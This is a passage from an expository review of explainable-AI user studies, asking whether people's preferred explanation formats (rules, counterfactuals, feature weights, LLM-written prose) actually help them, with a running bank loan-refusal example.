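People chose the text 200 times out of 300, and 45 of the 60 chose it more often than the picture. The preference was significant for all of the five pairs except the third, for which the researchers had deliberately chosen a small, simple picture. For that pair, 36 people chose the text and 24 chose the picture (p = 0.08). The researchers see this as evidence that people weren't choosing text out of habit. But for another pair from the same network, the split was 41 to 19, and chance could easily explain the difference between those two results.

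Added features can't explain this preference, but the written rules and pictures still differed in content. A written rule can explicitly cover a whole class, while a picture shows a particular arrangement, and the reader has to work out which parts are typical. This difference may have mattered more because participants were asked to consider first whether the explanation would apply to every member of the class. Someone who wanted to know about a single member might have preferred the picture.

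The text was also a rule, so the study compares words with pictures, not written accounts with rules. It gives the bank a reason to write its two-condition rule as a sentence instead of drawing it as a diagram, but it does not show that applicants prefer prose to weights.

### Plausible accounts of the wrong strategy

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, came closer to comparing prose with a rule. They explained the moves of software agents that rescue victims in a simulated building. An agent might clear rubble as soon as it finds any, or explore every room first. The researchers built a surrogate decision tree of the agent's behaviour and took the path that led to its current move. They then presented the move to 29 students in four ways:

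- a template that put the decision path into words
- prose that a language model wrote from the same path
- prose that a language model wrote from samples of the agent's past situations and moves, without the path
- an explanation by a human expert

Students compared the path-based prose with each of the other three explanations and said which better helped them understand the agent's next action. They preferred the prose to the template (p < 0.001), although both came from the same rule.

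Students may have preferred the language model's explanations because they were more fluent, but those explanations also included an interpretation of the path. If the path only checks which rooms the agent has explored, the language model's explanation can include the inference that the agent is exploring, whereas readers of the template have to infer this themselves. Students may therefore have valued the stated purpose more than the smoother sentences. Adding the purpose to the template would have tested this.

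The comparison between the two kinds of prose is more worrying. In a separate check, an expert judged 20 explanations of each kind, all for moves by an exploring agent that would also have fitted the other strategy. The explanations based on the path identified the strategy correctly in 18 of the 20 cases, and those based on past moves in none. The language model tended to assume that the agent would clear rubble first, which sounds sensible for a rescuer.

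Yet students showed no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some said they knew an explanation did not match the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of an agent with a different strategy. Students also could not reliably pick out the false statements. They were much better at predicting the agent's next move with the prose based on the path, which was more accurate.

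Students preferred the human expert's explanations to the language model's (p < 0.001), so they noticed some differences in quality between fluent texts. But all the participants were university students, and the language models were from 2023 or earlier. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to notice.

The bank could separate fluency from content by having a language model write an account using only the applicant's three contributions of −2, 0 and −2. Applicants would then compare this account with a template listing the same numbers, and with an equally fluent account that wrongly cites debts instead of missed payments. If they preferred the correct account to the template but not to the false account, the bank would know that they were choosing based on fluency. It would also have to check every letter for mistakes before sending it, because customers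 would be unlikely to notice them.

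## Why do people disagree about which explanation is best?

Which explanation people prefer depends partly on what the model decided, whether the decision surprised them and what they want to do about it. There is much less evidence that preferences depend on lasting traits such as expertise or thinking style. Studies of these traits have mostly found small effects or none.

### Real disagreement or chance?

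Suppose 100 applicants each choose once between the bank's rule and a counterfactual, and the choices split 50 to 50. The applicants may have no preference and have picked at random, or half may strongly prefer the rule and the other half strongly prefer the counterfactual. If nobody has a preference, the bank could send everyone either explanation, but if the applicants are divided, sending everyone the same one would disappoint half of them.

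Repeated choices can show whether people have a stable favourite or pick at random. If each applicant chooses for ten different loan decisions, people who pick at random have only an 11% chance of choosing the same type eight or more times, while people who pick their favourite 90% of the time have a 93% chance. The correlation between two answers from the same person would be 0 for people who pick at random and 0.64 for people with a favourite. This correlation makes it harder for researchers to rank explanations, but it is what the bank wants to find here.

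Repeated choices can show that people differ, but not why. To look for reasons, researchers can compare people on a trait they measured beforehand, or use software to group people who gave similar answers. Software finds groups even in random answers, so researchers need to check groups like the three clusters in the heart-disease study in a new sample. The bank would write down a prediction based on the first sample, such as "applicants under 30 prefer the rule", and test it on people outside that sample.

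Comparing groups also takes many more people than measuring an overall preference. The bank needed about 194 people to detect a 60:40 split. To detect a difference between 60% of novices and 50% of experts choosing the rule, it would need about 387 people in each group, or about four times as many in total.

### Six explanations in six situations

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, ran the broadest test of personal and situational causes. They surveyed people in the US online in 2022 and analysed the answers of 698. Each person read about one decision, which the researchers assigned at random: a refused loan, a driving app's warning of a late arrival, a good or bad medical result, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of it:

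| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| Complete | all the reasons, with no comparison |
| Counterfactual | what would have had to differ about the person |
| Contrast with others | how the person differs from people with the opposite outcome |
| Contrast over time | what has changed since the person had the opposite outcome |
| Similar cases, full | people with the same outcome, with all the reasons |
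| Similar cases, brief | people with the same outcome, with only the main reasons |

Across all six decisions, people ranked the complete explanation highest for detail, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference, and the brief version of similar cases lowest on all five. They found it harder to pick out the important points in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it helped them most to understand the decision. They also ranked it above the second, third and fourth explanations in the table, which are contrastive, meaning they compare the decision with a different outcome. Many researchers expect people to like contrastive explanations because people often explain things to each other that way.

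The order of preference changed with the decision. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with others were the most popular. For the late arrival, the contrast over time did about as well as the complete explanation, and for the bad medical result, the contrast with others did about as well. In their discussion, Ahn and colleagues describe contrastive explanations as less effective under time pressure and for win-or-lose decisions, but the rankings they report show the opposite.

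Because the researchers assigned the decisions at random, differences between the participants are unlikely to explain these changes. However, a refused loan differs from a film recommendation in stakes, outcome and how much people know about the subject. The conjoint study isolated the effect of the outcome better, and preferences between formats changed with the outcome there too.

The content of the explanations could also have affected the rankings. In the survey, 135 people justified their rankings by mentioning particular features, and for the loan these were most often income and employment. The loan counterfactual named both, and may have done well because people already thought those facts were decisive.

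### How much did personal traits matter?

Ahn and colleagues also recorded people's age, gender, education and decision-making style (for example, whether they reason things through, follow their intuition or avoid deciding). They asked how motivated and able people felt to make sense of the decision. They then used path analysis, which estimates how one factor affects another, both directly and through intermediate steps. An effect of 0.1 means when the first factor rises by one standard deviation, the second rises by a tenth of a standard deviation.

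People's rankings depended most on how much they thought an explanation helped them understand the decision, which is an opinion of the explanation rather than a trait of the person. Among the traits, people with more education found the complete explanation more understandable, and people who felt less able to make sense of the decision found the brief similar cases more useful.

Most of the published effects of traits are between about 0.05 and 0.2, and effects that work through several steps are even smaller. For example, younger people were more likely to avoid decisions (0.14), people who avoid decisions felt less able (−0.11), and people who felt more able found the brief similar cases less useful (−0.1). Multiplying the three gives an effect of age of about 0.0015, which is negligible. The researchers also fitted models for five ratings of each of six explanations, so some of the weaker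 effects are probably false positives.

People's comments suggest stronger disagreements. Fourteen participants wrote that they disliked comparisons with other people, and on average they ranked the counterfactual first and the two kinds of similar cases last. Another 17 liked comparisons with similar people and ranked the two kinds of similar cases first and second. An overall average hides this disagreement. But participants wrote the comments to justify rankings they had just made, so the comments were bound to match the rankings. A better test would ask people how they feel about comparisons before they rank the explanations, then check whether their answers predict their rankings.

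### Do novices prefer local explanations and experts global ones?

Researchers often repeat this claim, and *Gamut*, a 2019 study by Hohman, Head and colleagues, seems to support it. They watched 12 data scientists at a large technology company use a program, also called Gamut, to explore two models each. The program explains a model globally, with a curve for each feature showing how its value affects predictions, and locally, with a waterfall plot of one prediction. Half had only a year of experience with machine learning, and the other data scientists had at least three.

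Hohman and colleagues noticed that novices tended to use local explanations, while more expert participants used global ones more often. The most expert moved easily between the two. However, the paper gives no counts, and all 12 participants used both kinds. Even if five of the six newer data scientists had leaned towards local explanations and only two of the other six had, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.24).

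The researchers also partly determined what participants used by giving them about ten questions to answer on each model. The novices were professional data scientists, so the study provides no evidence about loan applicants. Hohman and colleagues write that people who build models may prefer global explanations and people who use them may prefer local ones, but they present this as an idea from earlier work, not as their own finding.

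"Expert" can also mean someone who knows the subject rather than machine learning. The nine legal experts who assessed loan explanations preferred local ones, but their task was to judge letters to individual customers, while data scientists usually have to judge whole models. To find out whether expertise itself matters, researchers would have to give novices and experts the same task.

### Do people who enjoy thinking want different explanations?

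"Need for cognition" is psychologists' term for how much a person enjoys mental effort. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) measured it with six questions, then had 288 people accept or reject eight loan applications, with a small bonus for each correct decision. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's predictions with its confidence and accuracy. The other four groups also saw one type of explanation each: similar past cases, SHAP weights, anchors or counterfactuals.

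Cau and Spano split people at the median score into a low and a high group. They expected the high group to make more accurate decisions with explanations and to find the task less demanding, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.78 for accuracy and p = 0.47 for mental load). The accuracy result is fairly precise, with a 95% interval from about 4 percentage points worse to 6 points better for people who are right about half the time. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between the types of explanation.

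People with a high need for cognition and people with a low one both ranked the applicant's details as most important to their decisions, the explanation second and the information about the AI last. The researchers had also predicted that the low group would instead rely more on the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy than on the explanation.

Splitting people at the median puts someone just below it in a different group from someone just above it, even though their scores are nearly the same. If scores follow a bell curve, this loses as much information as discarding more than a third of the participants. Cau and Spano themselves criticise the practice because it can create unequal groups and make results hard to reproduce. But the split does not explain their null results on accuracy and load, since they found no effect with the original scores either.

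The study doesn't rule out an effect of thinking style on preference, because no participant saw both counterfactuals and SHAP weights and could choose between them. It found only that counterfactuals were harder for people to understand (p = 0.015). The conjoint study linked reflective thinking to a stronger preference for specific features, but that concerns how detailed an explanation is, not its type.

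### When the model does something unexpected

People may want a different explanation when a decision surprises them. An applicant who expected a loan and asks "Why was I refused?" may mean "Why was I refused instead of approved?" A counterfactual explanation, which gives the reasons the outcome was not a different one, would seem to answer this better than a factual explanation, which gives the reasons for the outcome. Riveiro and Thill (2021) tested this idea in *That's (not) the output I expected!* with 181 people, who saw a program's classifications of texts with factual or counterfactual explanations.

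Factual explanations suited people when the output matched their expectations. When it didn't, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although the counterfactual ones appeared to contain some of what people needed. Detecting that a user is surprised would therefore not be enough to determine what explanation a system should give.

Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, asked people what explanations they wanted. When an AI system's output matched their expectations, most people wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it didn't match, people who chose from a list disagreed, while people who answered in their own words slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings produced the output.

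Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers ask. The options listed in *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) appear to be a factual, counterfactual or hybrid explanation, other information, and no explanation. If so, people who wanted a mechanistic explanation had no option that clearly matched.

Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, tried to address readers' surprise at a prediction. Their basic explanation gave the path through a decision tree that led to the prediction. A longer version began with what a reader might have expected. For example, it would state that children with good childcare usually go on a nursery's waiting list, but that those whose parents also have demanding jobs and whose health is average almost always get priority.

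The 83 participants guessed each prediction, then compared the two explanations side by side:

| | Longer version | Basic version | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery places | 112 | 45 | 13 | 35 |
| Telecom customers leaving | 117 | 78 | 11 | 46 |

For nursery places, people preferred the longer version whether or not they had guessed correctly, but for telecom customers, they preferred it only when the prediction contradicted their guess. Surprise also affected the nursery ratings. On a 1-to-5 scale of how well each version helped people understand the AI's reasoning, the longer version scored 3.61 whether or not they had guessed correctly, while the basic version scored 3.20 after a correct guess and 2.66 after a wrong one.

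The longer version averaged about 60 words and the basic one 29, so some people may have preferred more detail. But length alone can't explain why surprise made a difference. Each participant judged five or six pairs, so the table can't show whether the same people chose the longer version every time.

Surprise may also help explain why people prefer different explanations after a refusal than after an approval. Loan applicants usually hope to be approved and may expect it, so a refusal is often both bad news and a surprise.

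### What does the person want to do?

In a second experiment, Maruf and colleagues asked 89 people to imagine being three patients whose risk of heart disease a model had predicted. Each patient came with a goal: to understand the prediction, to change it or to keep it. Participants read a basic explanation and then chose at least three of six follow-up questions. These were the most popular:

| Goal | First | Second | Third |
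|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | What would change the prediction? | Which factors does the AI ignore? | Why not the other prediction? |
| Change | What would change the prediction? | What if one factor changed? | Which factors does the AI use? |
| Keep | What would leave the prediction the same? | What would change the prediction? | Which factors does the AI use? |

Whatever their goal, people wanted to know what would change the prediction. When their goal was to change it, they also rated this information as more useful than the basic explanation (6.27 against 5.12 out of 7). For the other two goals, usefulness ratings did not differ significantly between the explanations.

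When one person chose questions for two different goals, the overlap between the two sets averaged 0.34 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Maruf and colleagues conclude that explanations should depend on the goal. But nobody chose questions twice for the same goal, and people's choices might have differed almost as much if they had. Each goal was also paired with a different patient, whose details could have influenced the choices. Pairing every patient with each of the three goals would have separated the effect of the goal from the effect of the patient.

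### Should explanations differ from person to person?

A difference between groups justifies tailoring explanations only if the groups have different favourites. Suppose a bank can send customers one of two explanations, one of which is a rule, and 70% of novices and 55% of experts prefer the rule. The bank should still send everyone the rule, because most people in both groups prefer it. If only 40% of experts preferred it, and there were as many experts as novices, sending everyone the rule would satisfy 55% of people, while sending each group its favourite would satisfy 65%.

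None of these studies shows that a trait reliably reverses people's favourite type of explanation, so the evidence doesn't justify tailoring explanations to applicants' personalities or thinking styles. There is better evidence for tailoring them to the decision, because people's favourite type changed between decisions in the survey by Ahn and colleagues. This is also easier, since the bank already knows whether it refused the loan but would have to test applicants to learn their need for cognition. Tailoring to applicants' expectations is harder, because how to model them is still a research question in *How to Tailor Explanations from AI Systems to Users' Expectations*, a Jönköping University project led by Riveiro.

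Applicants' goals vary too, but the bank can ask about them. It could send a short explanation with a few follow-up questions to choose from, as Maruf and colleagues did. Their participants felt less need for further information after the third answer than after the first or second. If the bank still wanted to try tailoring explanations to applicants' traits, it could do so for a random half of them, send the other half the most popular explanation, and ask everyone afterwards whether they would have preferred the alternative.

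## Does the preferred explanation help people more?

Preference is a poor guide to which explanation helps people more. In two studies, most people preferred a type of explanation that led to worse results in difficult cases, when the AI was wrong or when its advice didn't fit circumstances it had no data on. In a third, people were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. But people sometimes do perform better with the explanation they prefer, and "helping" can mean several things.

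### Three tests

An applicant who rates an explanation 5 out of 5 for clarity is reporting how clear it feels. Researchers use three main tests to find out what people can actually do with an explanation.

In forward simulation, people predict the model's decision on a new case. An applicant with an income of 5, debts of 2 and one missed payment scores 10 − 6 − 1 = 3 in the invented loan model, so the correct prediction is approval.

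In counterfactual simulation, people see a case, the model's decision and an explanation of it, then predict what the model would decide if the case were changed. If the refused applicant had debts of 0.5 instead of 1, for example, the score would rise from 1 to 2.5 and the bank would approve the loan. Someone who has read the local weights, where debts contribute 0, could easily predict a refusal. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes both tests as measuring whether an explanation is useful to its reader, not whether it is faithful to the model's inner workings.

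Decision accuracy is how often people's decisions are right when they have the AI's help, for example whether a loan officer lends to people who repay. People can decide accurately without understanding the AI. If the AI is right 75% of the time, an officer who always follows it will also be right 75% of the time, even without reading the explanations. Understanding the AI improves the officer's accuracy only by helping them recognize when to overrule it.

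### Predictions before and after an explanation

In a 2018 comparison of LIME with anchors, students could skip cases they were unsure about, which favoured anchors. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made people answer every question. They also tested people on cases other than the ones explained, because a LIME explanation can give away the model's output. The model was wrong in half of the cases, so people could not do well just by guessing the true label.

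The 32 participants were undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples of the model's predictions and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The counterfactual test also had a round without explanations and a round with them. Any improvement between rounds should therefore come from the explanations or from practice.

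The students saw one of five types of explanation: LIME, anchors, a similar past case with its important features, a series of changes that led to the opposite prediction, or all four combined. They rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system "thought what it did". The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points for both tests combined. Before the explanations, accuracy was about 71% for the income data and 63% for the film reviews.

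| | Income: change | Income: rating | Reviews: change | Reviews: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | 5.36 | +1.0 | 4.78 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | 4.99 | +1.7 | 3.86 |
| Similar case | +1.7 | 4.20 | +3.7 | 4.45 |
| Series of changes | +5.3 | 4.61 | −1.9 | 3.85 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | 5.10 | +3.8 | 4.47 |

Only LIME's gain on the income data was significant (p = 0.014). When Hase and Bansal split the results by test instead of by data, the only significant result was a 9.5-point improvement in counterfactual simulation from showing a similar case (p = 0.032). In total, two of the 20 comparisons were significant, and chance alone would produce one on average. LIME's 6-point lead over anchors on the income data is well within the margin of error.

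The combined explanation had the second-highest rating for the income data but the smallest gain. In a more direct test of the link, the researchers found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to make the right prediction in the counterfactual test. For the income data, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points. The study was too small to show that ratings are uninformative, because if the true figure were near the top of that range, a rating of 6 instead of 4 would go with a gain almost as large as LIME's.

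### More satisfaction, similar accuracy

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found a clearer gap between ratings and performance. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on units drunk, weight, sex, drinking time and whether the person has eaten. They made 40 predictions, receiving feedback after each, and then another 40 without feedback. The feedback came in three versions:

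- counterfactual: with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit
- causal: "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"
- description only: "John is over the limit"

| | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (out of 40) | Trust (out of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were more satisfied with the counterfactuals than with the causal explanations, by about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.002), and trusted the app more (p < 0.001). Their predictions were also more accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but this difference was not statistically significant. Based on the published averages, the true effect on accuracy could be anywhere from about 1.5 points worse to 6 points better.

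The higher ratings for counterfactual explanations had some basis. The causal explanation repeats a number already on the screen, while the counterfactual adds a value on the other side of the limit, which hints at where the limit lies. The counterfactual group was also the only one that predicted significantly better than the group given descriptions (p = 0.003). People seem to have noticed that counterfactuals gave them more information, but their ratings exaggerated how much it helped. People rated causal explanations lowest of all, below descriptions that gave no reason, although they predicted no worse with causal explanations than with descriptions.

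In an experiment where 286 people answered questions with a virtual assistant's help, Silva and colleagues also found differences in ratings but not in performance. Participants rated the clarity, usability and predictability of their assistant's explanations on 30 statements, for a total score between 30 and 210, and answered a separate trust questionnaire.

| Explanation | Explanation rating | Trust |
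|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 | 64.7 |
| Similar past cases | 172 | 66.2 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 | 63.5 |
| Feature weights | 167 | 61.8 |
| Share of experts choosing each answer | 166 | 60.5 |
| Decision tree | 164 | 61.0 |
| None | 158 | 63.1 |
| Table of probabilities | 145 | 61.3 |

Only counterfactuals were rated significantly higher than no explanation (p = 0.012). Silva and colleagues found no significant differences between explanation types in how many questions people answered correctly, how long they took, how much they trusted the assistant or how often they followed it. The assistant was wrong on five of the 14 questions, so a good explanation could have helped.

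People who gave higher ratings answered slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was only 0.15, so ratings account for about 2% of the variation in scores. Even this small correlation may exist because good scores raised ratings. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after each question, so those doing well may have given the assistant some of the credit.

### Similar ratings for empty explanations

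Ratings can also stay the same when performance differs. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked people to practise chess puzzles with an AI assistant and then solve others alone. During practice, one group received no explanations and another received placebic ones, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third received what the researchers call actionable explanations, which contain something people can reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." A fork attacks two pieces at once.

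In the test, people who had received actionable explanations scored higher on a measure of speed and accuracy than those who had received placebic ones (0.129 against 0.102, p = 0.02), but not significantly higher than those who had received none (0.110). The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice or the assistant, and the two groups given explanations rated them about equally helpful. However, the analysis excluded the 44% of test attempts that were unfinished, very slow or full of mistakes. People who had learned little would be expected to make such attempts, so the comparison of scores is weak.

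*Beyond Satisfaction* reports another experiment by the same researchers, with a different task and 189 new participants. The participants chose the ages at which invented people should claim their US Social Security pensions to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After practice, their choices were wrong by an average of 2.5 years with actionable explanations, 3.1 with placebic ones and 2.9 with none. Participants given actionable explanations did significantly better than those given placebic ones (p = 0.003). They also earned significantly larger bonuses than those given no explanation (p = 0.04), but the reduction in error was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

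In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the two groups that received explanations were almost equally satisfied with the assistant. Their average ratings were equivalent to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). Participants tended to rate the actionable explanations as more helpful, but the researchers could establish neither a difference (p = 0.09) nor equivalence.

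People who made smaller errors rated the practice session and the explanations' helpfulness higher. But they gave these ratings after a test that had shown them their error and bonus for every answer, so success may have raised the ratings, as it may have in the study by Silva and colleagues.

In both experiments, each participant saw only one kind of explanation. Someone who read "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run" had nothing to compare it with, like the people in Hsee's study who saw only one set of dinnerware. If they had also seen "This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later," they might have noticed that the first sentence gave no reason. The experiments show that people can miss that an explanation is empty when they rate it alone, but they don't show that people would choose an empty explanation over a useful one.

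### When the task changed the preference

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) let people compare two types of explanation. They showed participants photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgements with either examples (four photographs of meals it had classed as similar) or a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants saw 12 meals with each type.

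In the first experiment, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer, which is a form of forward simulation. In the second, 65 people judged the fat content themselves, with the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Predicting the AI: examples | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Deciding: examples | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this type | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
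| Trusted this type more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

Most people preferred the examples when they had to predict the AI, and the ingredients when they had to decide for themselves. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large reversal, and the researchers found the same main results when they repeated both experiments. But people deciding for themselves were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with the ingredients than with the examples (p = 0.01).

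Buçinca and colleagues suspect that mental effort is the reason. People must work through an explanation to predict the AI, so they favour the type that is easier to use, and they found the ingredient lists harder. When people make their own decisions, they can skip that work and accept the AI's advice. Another 11 people thought aloud while making decisions, and eight preferred the examples, as people did in the prediction task. Talking may have made them study the explanations more closely.

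When the AI was right, people made the correct decision slightly more often with ingredients, the preferred type, than with examples (81% versus 78%), although this difference was not significant. If this difference and the one found when the AI was wrong are both real, examples lead to more correct decisions overall only if the AI is wrong more than one time in six. This AI was wrong one time in four, and overall accuracy was about 74% with examples and 73% with ingredients. Both figures are higher than the 68% accuracy of people who received the AI's advice without explanations, but accepting all of the advice would have given 75%.

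### Clear instructions and slower plans

A refused applicant usually wants a different decision next time. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) tested which explanations help people achieve this. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed, and chose up to four courses for each student to take before reapplying. Participants earned a larger bonus the sooner a student could reapply successfully.

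The model that made the decisions had no data on the course timetable. In some cases, following the explanation exactly took three semesters, although another choice of courses would have worked in two.

In each of three experiments, about 100 people used two types of explanation. One was always a ranked list of the three most important skills. The researchers call these lists reason codes, and lenders already use similar ones in credit scoring. The table compares this list with the other type of explanation in each experiment. The last column covers only successful applications where the explanation and the timetable conflicted.

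| Rival to the ranked list | Preferred the rival | Accepted: rival / list | Semesters: rival / list |
|---|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 74% | 78.5% / 77.2% | 2.90 / 2.47 |
| Bar chart of weights | 76% | 81.0% / 79.2% | 2.62 / 2.52 |
| Two counterfactuals | 75% | 88.1% / 72.3% | 2.95 / 2.36 |

In each experiment, about three quarters of people preferred the rival explanation. Two counterfactuals raised acceptances by 16 percentage points, while a single counterfactual and the bar chart did not significantly increase them. All three rivals led to slower plans when the timetable conflicted. So in the experiment with two counterfactuals, people preferred the explanation that helped them more with getting accepted but less with getting accepted quickly.

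The bonuses can be used to roughly combine the two results. Participants earned 5 cents if the student succeeded in two semesters and 1 cent if it took three. If the acceptance rates in the first experiment were the same for every timetable, participants earned an average of 1.1 cents per case with the counterfactual and 2.4 cents with the list when there was a conflict. When there was no conflict, they earned slightly more with the counterfactual, 3.9 cents against 3.6.

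Most people given a counterfactual took the courses it named. People given the list had to make their own plan, and they mentioned timing more often when they described their choices. When Upadhyay and colleagues asked which explanation people preferred, they showed both types beside a refused application, but without a timetable. Many people praised the counterfactual for being specific, but they might have answered differently if they had seen a conflicting timetable.

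The bank's counterfactuals could fail in the same way. An applicant who can't work longer hours because of childcare gains little from reading that an income of 3.5 would have been enough. They would need to know that paying off a third of their debts would also have worked. But a list of features doesn't always help. The ranked list in these experiments was based on the weights of the whole model, and a similar list for the bank would put debts first. The applicant's local weights give debts a contribution of 0, so a list based on them would make debts look irrelevant, even though paying some off is the easiest solution.

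### Easy to read, easy to misread

People may like an explanation because it is easy to read and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In experiments by Collaris and colleagues, most people could tell from a SHAP chart which features mattered most, but nearly all of them also wrongly thought the chart showed what would happen to the price if a feature increased.

Counterfactuals can lead to a different mistake. Some of the people advising students assumed that the skill with the largest suggested improvement was the most important. But a counterfactual gives only one combination of changes that works, and the size of a change also depends on where the student started. Similarly, the bank's applicant might read "one missed payment instead of two" and conclude that missed payments matter more to the bank than debts, although the weight on debts is three times as large.

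Anchors are easy to read but often give no information about the case a reader cares about. In one of the film reviews used by Hase and Bansal, the anchor for the model's positive prediction was the word "bittersweet". The test used a version of the sentence with "teary" in its place and a few other changes. The anchor did not apply to the new sentence, so readers could not use it to predict whether the model's prediction would change. Across all the explanation types, only seven of 13 answers to this question were correct.

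If people rate an explanation before trying to use it, their rating can't reflect mistakes like these. *Beyond Satisfaction* cites a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues in which people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after taking a test. This suggests that asking people only after they have used the explanations would be an easy way to improve any preference study. In the 2018 anchors experiment, students voted after about an hour of use, and most of them preferred the type of explanation with which they had usually been more accurate.

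### The case for preference

An explanation can't help people who don't read it. In the experiments above, the explanations appeared on screen and the researchers paid most participants for their attention, but more than half of those in Chan's loan experiment turned down a free explanation. Suppose one explanation improves its readers' decisions by 10 percentage points but only 40% of people read it, while a more popular one improves them by 6 points and 80% read it. The average gains across everyone are 4 and 4.8 points, so the more popular explanation helps more overall.

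Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and its explanations. None of the studies above tested whether people read their preferred type more carefully. The meal experiment gives some reason to doubt that they do, since people may have relied on the AI more when shown ingredient lists because they did not want to check them.

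People affected by a decision may also have a claim to the form of explanation they want, regardless of how it scores in tests. An applicant refused by a bank doesn't work there and has no duty to learn to predict its decisions. They may want a plain sentence because they find it respectful, or a list of reasons because they intend to complain. One participant in the internship study preferred the ranked list because it felt "more like advice" and left more choice.

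How much weight an applicant's preference for a form of explanation should carry depends on the reason for it. If they want a written account because they find charts cold, no experiment can show that they are mistaken. But if they want a counterfactual because they think it will get them the loan sooner, an experiment can test that belief. Giving them the counterfactual without mentioning that it might slow them down would respect their choice but ignore why they made it.

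Performance tests are also only stand-ins for what matters in real life, and their results can conflict. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that used three such tests. The 236 participants estimated house prices with an AI's help and received feature weights, an ordinary counterfactual, a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature, or no explanation.

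- When people saw the AI's prediction and the explanation, only those with ranges estimated the true price significantly better than those without explanations.
- When people then had to predict the AI's output for new houses without help, no group did significantly better than another.
- When people could leave the estimate to the AI, those with ranges did so more often than those without explanations, but not if some facts about the house were hidden.

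The ranges therefore look useful only by the first test. Röber and colleagues call them clearly superior to the other types, but the differences between types were not significant, even on that test. Greater reliance on the AI is also hard to interpret. It improved accuracy here because people usually made larger errors than the AI, but with a worse AI it would have reduced accuracy.

A high test score can also reflect something other than understanding. Participants in the first meal experiment predicted the AI equally well with both types of explanation, so that test did not reveal the difference in catching mistakes. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* notes in its subtitle a further problem when researchers use a language model instead of a person to make the predictions, which is that the language model can bypass the explanation.

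### When should the bank go by preference?

Preference is the right measure when the explanations contain the same information and people do equally well with them. If applicants find the same three reasons as easy to use when written in a sentence as when shown in a chart, the bank has no better basis for choosing a format than which one they prefer. Preference also matters when the bank wants to know which explanations people will open, although counting how many people open each one is more reliable than asking them.

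Preference is misleading when readers can't see what is wrong with an explanation. An applicant can't tell from the two-condition loan rule that it leaves out missed payments, or from a counterfactual that there is a quicker route to approval. People who have never had to act on the explanation, or who have only seen easy cases, are especially likely to miss such problems.

The bank should therefore test explanations first, using a task that matches the reader. It could ask applicants to plan a successful new application under realistic limits on their time and money, and ask loan officers to find cases where the model is wrong. Developers and auditors need to predict how the model behaves, so simulation tests suit them best. The bank could then drop any explanation that does clearly worse and let people choose among the rest after using them. If applicants still wanted the counterfactual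 after trying to plan with both it and the ranked list, the bank could send them two counterfactuals, including at least one that doesn't depend on earning more.
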